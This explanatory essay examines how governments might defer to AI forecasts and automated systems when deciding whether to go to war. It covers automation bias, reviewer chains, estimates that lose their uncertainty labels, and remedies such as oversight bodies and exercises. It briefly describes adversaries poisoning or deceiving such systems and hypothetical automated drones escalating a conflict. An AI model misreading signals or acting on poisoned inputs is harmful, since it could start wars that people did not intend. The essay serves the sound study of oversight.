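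People can defer to a machine both when it advises them and when it fires automatically, but they do so at different times. A leader who authorises an automated defence relies on its designers and their tests, perhaps years before a crisis. When the system fires, nobody has a recommendation to overrule, so experiments in which people accept or reject advice do little to predict what will happen.

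One danger of automated self-defence is that the machine may misread an adversary's intentions. Erskine and Miller summarise a scenario by Deeks in which underwater drones start a war, partly because one of them cannot interpret a warning shot that might have made a human captain turn back. Assaad and Williams (2026), in *Technology and tactics*, cite a wargame study that found a similar problem. AI systems interpreted human signals of deterrence poorly, which made escalation more likely.

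Both routes can also occur in the same crisis. If a drone sank a submarine, the government that lost it might use software to judge whether the attack was deliberate.

### What governments use today

The documented use of AI in decisions to go to war is indirect. Intelligence agencies use it to collect and analyse information, some of which reaches the people who make those decisions. Assaad and Williams wrote in January 2026 that, to their knowledge, AI decision-support systems had no other role in the resort to force. Because governments deliberate about war in secret, a government could use such a system for years before outsiders found out.

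Companies and soldiers have tested software that predicts attacks. Between 2019 and 2021, a US special forces unit and Silicon Valley contractors tried out Raven Sentry, which forecast insurgent attacks in Afghanistan using sources including weather data, news reports and satellite images, reportedly with 70% accuracy. The consultancy Rhombus Power says its models predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine about four months ahead, but one reported success does not show how often the models predicted invasions that did not happen.

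General-purpose AI models are also available to officials. In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir agreed to offer Anthropic's Claude models to US defence and intelligence agencies, and in 2025 the Pentagon put a version of Google's Gemini on its own AI platform. These arrangements are not evidence that anyone has asked a model whether to go to war.

Erskine and Miller call more direct use of AI in decisions to go to war "imminent and inevitable", though they concede that their proposal "remains speculative". They argue that AI has already spread through other kinds of decision-making, that states fear falling behind their rivals, and that technology companies profit from military sales. These are good reasons to expect governments to buy the software, but a government could buy it and still not consult it about starting a war. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) also questions how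 far AI's commercial success is a guide to its military use, because commercial AI benefits from favourable institutions that may not exist in war.

Software for fighting a war could influence the decision to start one, even if nobody consults it about that decision. A leader who learns that his staff can prepare more than 1,000 targets for the first day may expect a quicker and cheaper war.

### Why leaders might defer

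Kahn warns that automation bias in national security could lead to unintended escalation or war. A leader's position might encourage that bias. A president knows that generals, diplomats and intelligence chiefs have interests to protect. A computer's estimate can look impartial by comparison, although people chose its data and decided what it should predict. The KGB's index of relative strength gave the Politburo an estimate of this kind.

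Erskine and Miller expect language models to make the problem worse because they seem human. Someone who thinks that a model deliberates and seeks the truth may treat its output as a considered judgement. Erskine and Miller argue that the models do neither and only predict the next likely symbol. That description is contested, but their argument about deference requires only that a model's fluency leads people to trust it more than its record justifies. The study of tutoring decisions provides some evidence for this, since the AI's written reasoning increased over-reliance.

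People who rely on a machine may also lose the skill to work without it, as perhaps happened to the Polish endoscopists. Most heads of government have little of this skill to lose, because they rarely or never decide whether to start a war. The loss would matter more among the analysts and officers who might otherwise notice a mistake. Erskine and Miller also mention "moral deskilling", in which people who hand over ethical judgements get worse at making them.

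A cabinet may also be prone to *groupthink*, the tendency of a close group to suppress doubts to reach agreement. Ministers discussing a software estimate are still under pressure to agree, though the software is not, and they may settle on its estimate to avoid siding with a rival.

Finally, leaders might wrongly believe that a machine can bear some of the responsibility for a war, and so feel less responsible themselves. This extends Cummings's idea of a moral buffer from operators to heads of government. The effect may be weaker for leaders, because voters and historians usually blame a war on the leader who began it, whereas an officer can tell an inquiry that he followed the system.

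### Why they might not

The stakes may make leaders more careful. The Israeli personnel in the strike experiments were most reluctant to follow the machine when they expected many civilian casualties. Most participants in Tao's nuclear experiment also refused the AI's advice to attack, though the minority who accepted it would have started a nuclear war.

Leaders often have more time than an air-defence officer to question a machine's recommendation. In October 1962 President Kennedy and his advisers discussed the Soviet missiles in Cuba for most of a week before he announced a naval blockade, and several of them had at first favoured an air strike. After a nuclear alarm, though, a US president, who alone has the authority to order a launch, would have only minutes to decide, so time protects against deference much less in a sudden alarm than in a planned war.

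Leaders also hear from many advisers. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, and Erskine and Miller expect rival agencies to develop their own AI systems and produce competing assessments. They worry that this will confuse a leader in a crisis. Competing assessments could also help the leader, because an agency may look for a rival's mistakes if it would gain from exposing them. But that benefit would be lost if officials merged the assessments into one agreed text before the leader saw them.

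Some leaders go to war for reasons that no forecast would change. The military ethicist Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, lists revenge, fear and frustration among the emotions that have driven states into unwise wars. He sees AI advice's freedom from such emotions as a possible advantage, but a leader who wants revenge can ignore the advice.

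Leaders have rejected good intelligence, as Stalin did in 1941 when he dismissed repeated warnings that Germany was about to invade the Soviet Union. He had reason to doubt warnings from London because he suspected that Britain was trying to draw him into the war. He would not have had that reason to doubt a machine of his own, and he might have believed it more readily. His case therefore does not show how a leader would treat a machine's advice.

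### Advice that suits the leader

A leader might accept a machine's advice when it supports what he already wants and ignore it otherwise. Some of the Dutch participants in the experiments on selective adherence did this, although the civil servants tested later did not.

A president who wants a war could more easily find a machine assessment that supports him if he had several systems to choose from. Suppose five agencies each have a system with a 20% chance of wrongly predicting an enemy attack, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one gives a false warning is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, so the president would probably have a warning to cite. With a language model, he could also keep rewording the question until he liked the answer.

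Governments have used intelligence from human analysts selectively too. Britain's official inquiry into the 2003 Iraq war, led by Sir John Chilcot, concluded that the government had presented its judgements about Iraqi weapons with unjustified certainty. People still disagree about how much the intelligence persuaded ministers and how much it helped them justify a decision they already favoured.

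To tell deference from selective use, an investigator would need to know what a leader wanted before he saw the machine's assessment. Suppose a leader who favours war accepts nine of the ten assessments that support war and one of the ten that oppose it. He has followed the machine half the time and, judged by that figure alone, would seem neither biased towards it nor averse to it. Warning him about automation bias would not help, because he doesn't trust the machine.

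### The questions a forecast leaves out

Renic thinks a leader could avoid automation bias and still decide badly because of a machine. In *Tragic Reflection, Political Wisdom, and the Future of Algorithmic War* (2024), he mentions automation bias and lost skill but warns of a "potentially deeper" danger that institutions will adopt these systems uncritically and come to value data over political wisdom. The Centre for Military Studies at the University of Copenhagen summarises him as arguing that caution about automation bias is right but too narrow.

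Renic develops the argument through two principles from the *just war tradition*, a long-running debate about when war is morally permissible. The first is that states should not go to war without a reasonable prospect of success, and the second is that they should avoid limited strikes that are likely to escalate. Software can supply the probabilities that both principles seem to require, but somebody must decide what would count as success before anyone can calculate the chance of it. Renic suggests that success for Ukraine could mean retaking Crimea, recovering all the territory Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. These goals have different probabilities, and data cannot determine which of them is worth a war.

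His example of Libya separates this problem from automation bias. He thinks that if suitable software had existed in 2011, it would have correctly forecast NATO's swift victory over the Gaddafi regime. But the forecast would not have covered the country's political collapse after the war. Training a leader who relied on it to spot wrong recommendations would not have helped, because the recommendation contained no error.

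Renic also fears that software will draw attention to what it can count. One public index ranks 145 militaries by size, equipment, finances and other material factors, but luck and the will to fight also decide wars. In Vietnam, American officials relied heavily on statistics such as counts of enemy deaths, and neglected the country's history and culture.

The Vietnam example both supports and weakens his argument. It shows that officials do make this mistake, but they made it without AI, so it is unclear how much AI would add to it. Human experts also did badly in 2022, when many expected Russian forces to take Kyiv quickly. A leader could even ask a language model what might happen after a victory, and its answer might include something his advisers had missed.

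The disagreement is about whether a quick answer to the military question makes leaders less likely to ask the political one. Researchers could test this by giving half of a group of officials a forecast of victory and counting how many in each half ask about the aftermath. If Renic is right, fewer of those given the forecast should ask.

### Four reviewers

Before a machine's assessment reaches a cabinet, several people usually have a chance to correct it. Suppose software wrongly concludes that a neighbouring state is about to invade. An analyst, her supervisor, the head of the agency and the national security adviser each review the assessment, and each has a 50% chance of catching the mistake. If they check independently, the chance that all four miss it is

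$$0.5\times0.5\times0.5\times0.5=0.0625$$

or about 6%. If the last three simply trust the analyst, the chance is 50%. The file has four signatures in both cases, so the national security adviser may believe that he is seeing the one bad assessment in 16 that slips through, when half of them do.

Two other arrangements give results between these extremes:

| How the reviewers work | Wrong assessments that pass |
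|---|---|
| All four check independently | 6% |
| All four check, but 30% of errors come from a source they share | 30% |
| The last three check only one case in four | 33% |
| The last three trust the first | 50% |

The second row assumes that each reviewer still catches half of all errors but cannot catch any that come from the shared source, perhaps an outdated database. In the third row, everyone is busy, and each of the last three reviewers assumes that the others have probably checked. Erskine and Miller note that many small acts of deference can compound in this way within an organisation.

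Independent review can also block correct warnings. If four independent reviewers each wrongly reject 10% of correct warnings, and any one of them can block a warning, 34% of correct warnings will never reach the cabinet. A government may accept this if it worries more about starting a war by mistake than about a surprise attack. It could lose fewer correct warnings by having reviewers forward doubtful ones with their objections attached.

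### How a machine's estimate loses its label

People who summarise an assessment can also change what it means. Suppose a model puts the chance of an invasion within a month at 60%, and its developers think the true figure could be between 35% and 80%. The analyst writes that an invasion is "likely". Her supervisor shortens this to "signs point to an invasion" and moves the description of the model to an annex. The head of the agency then tells ministers, "We expect an invasion." Each change seems small, but the ministers do not learn that the estimate came from a machine or how uncertain it was.

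Qualifications disappear from human intelligence in the same way. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier stating that Iraq could deploy chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes. An official review led by Lord Butler later criticised the government for not explaining that the claim was believed to refer to battlefield weapons, not long-range missiles.

A minister who does not know that a machine made an estimate can decide how much to trust the agency, but cannot be biased for or against the machine. Surveys of leaders' attitudes to AI would then reveal little about its influence on them, and it would matter more how far analysts defer to it. If two agencies use the same model and neither mentions it, the minister may take their agreement as independent confirmation.

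Assaad and Williams are more concerned about machine influence that is hard to trace than about a leader who declares war because a machine recommends it. They imagine a system in which some models search sensor data for signs of conflict and others search intelligence reports and similar material for anomalies. The results form a threat analysis, which goes to the leader and to other models that suggest strategies. If the analysis wrongly reports an invasion, those models will suggest strategies for responding to one. The leader could mistake a detailed plan for evidence that the threat is real, although the plan only repeats the original error.

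Keeping the number and its origin in every summary would take little effort and might help, since the national security professionals in Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser's experiments were more cautious when they read probabilities as numbers. But the ministers would need the range as well as the 60%.

### From the laboratory to the cabinet

A decision about war differs from the experiments on officers, doctors and students partly because it is so rare. Insurgents in Afghanistan attacked often enough for Raven Sentry's developers to compare many forecasts with events, but states seldom invade one another, and each case is unusual. If a system would have predicted eight out of ten past invasions, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 44% to 97%. The system may do worse on new cases than this range suggests, because its developers knew how the ten crises had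 ended when they built it. A leader might also have to decide whether to trust a machine the first time it gives advice, without the dozens of trials that participants in many of the experiments had to learn about it.

Leaders may also never find out whether the machine was right. If a government attacks because software predicted an invasion, nobody can observe whether the invasion would have come. The other state will probably fight back, which may seem to confirm that it was hostile all along. If the government strengthens its defences instead and nothing happens, the software's supporters can argue that the defences deterred the attack. Researchers could partly solve a similar problem in the bail courts by comparing thousands of defendants, but no government has thousands of similar crises to compare.

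An adversary may also try to deceive the machine. One of Deeks's scenarios of an automated system starting a war by mistake is called the "Poisoned System". *Poisoning* usually means corrupting the data from which a model learns, but an adversary could also deceive an uncorrupted model by hiding real preparations or staging false ones. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies used double agents, fake radio traffic and dummy equipment to convince German commanders that the main attack would come near Calais. The different kinds of evidence agreed because the Allies had arranged them. Reviewers who checked a machine's warning against other sources could be misled in the same way, however careful they were.

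Most of the experiments also tested people working alone, whereas cabinets decide in groups. Skitka's pairs of students did no better than individuals, but they shared one screen and had the same aim. Ministers have different staffs, ambitions and sources of information. Some may want to prove a colleague wrong, but they may also fear contradicting a president who has made up his mind. Experiments on students cannot show which tendency would be stronger.

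The experiments apply best to the analysts who prepare assessments, because analysts, like the participants, make many similar judgements, often alone and with the machine's answer in front of them. The experiments also show that intelligent people can follow bad advice from a machine, but they give no basis for estimating how often heads of government would do so.

### Proposed remedies

The Erskine and Miller project has proposed several institutional remedies, and it sent policy recommendations to Australia's defence department in ANU's *AI Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making* (2025). The supporting evidence comes mostly from settings other than decisions to go to war.

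One proposal is for governments to train decision-makers to recognise the limits of AI, but a warning reduced only commission errors among Skitka's students. Ministers may also have little time for training and may leave office soon afterwards. Training analysts would probably do more good, because they would use the training every day.

Another is to reorganise institutions so that somebody has the job of challenging the group's view. In the chain of four reviewers, persuading one of the three trusting reviewers to check independently would cut the share of wrong assessments that pass from 50% to 25%. But that reviewer would need her own evidence and should reach a view before seeing the machine's. Answering first had benefits and drawbacks in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, and nobody knows whether the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks in a cabinet office.

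Erskine and Miller also summarise Sienknecht's proposal for an "AI oversight body", an advisory group that would help assign named people responsibility for decisions that nobody would otherwise answer for. The evidence on accountability is mixed. If the named people could not delay a decision or see the original data, they would be in what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", blamed for decisions they had little control over.

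Renic wants governments to preserve "slack", meaning time to weigh legal, moral and political concerns, even if that makes their decisions less efficient. He also proposes testing systems to find the points at which people lose real control. Extra time would help a government that is considering a war of choice, but taking it could be disastrous for a government under attack. A government could instead set different rules for different actions, such as letting officers raise the alert within minutes but requiring a longer review before they launch an attack. The American officers in 1979 and 1980 did something similar when they launched aircraft while they looked for confirmation.

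International commitments deal mainly with nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use them, and 61 states supported a similar principle in a non-binding document after a summit in Seoul that year. These pledges rule out a machine launching nuclear weapons by itself, but a president could approve a machine's recommendation without checking it and still comply. The pledges also do not cover the decision to start a conventional war.

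Governments could test some of these remedies in crisis exercises, in which officials already play the parts of ministers. An organiser could record each team's view, then give every team the same false warning, attributing it to a machine for half of them and to human analysts for the rest. She could also give some teams a challenger or a longer review and see whether they caught the error more often. Senior officials are hard to recruit, so she would need to combine results from many exercises. With ten teams in each group, if five caught the error in one group and two in the other, the difference could easily be due to chance.
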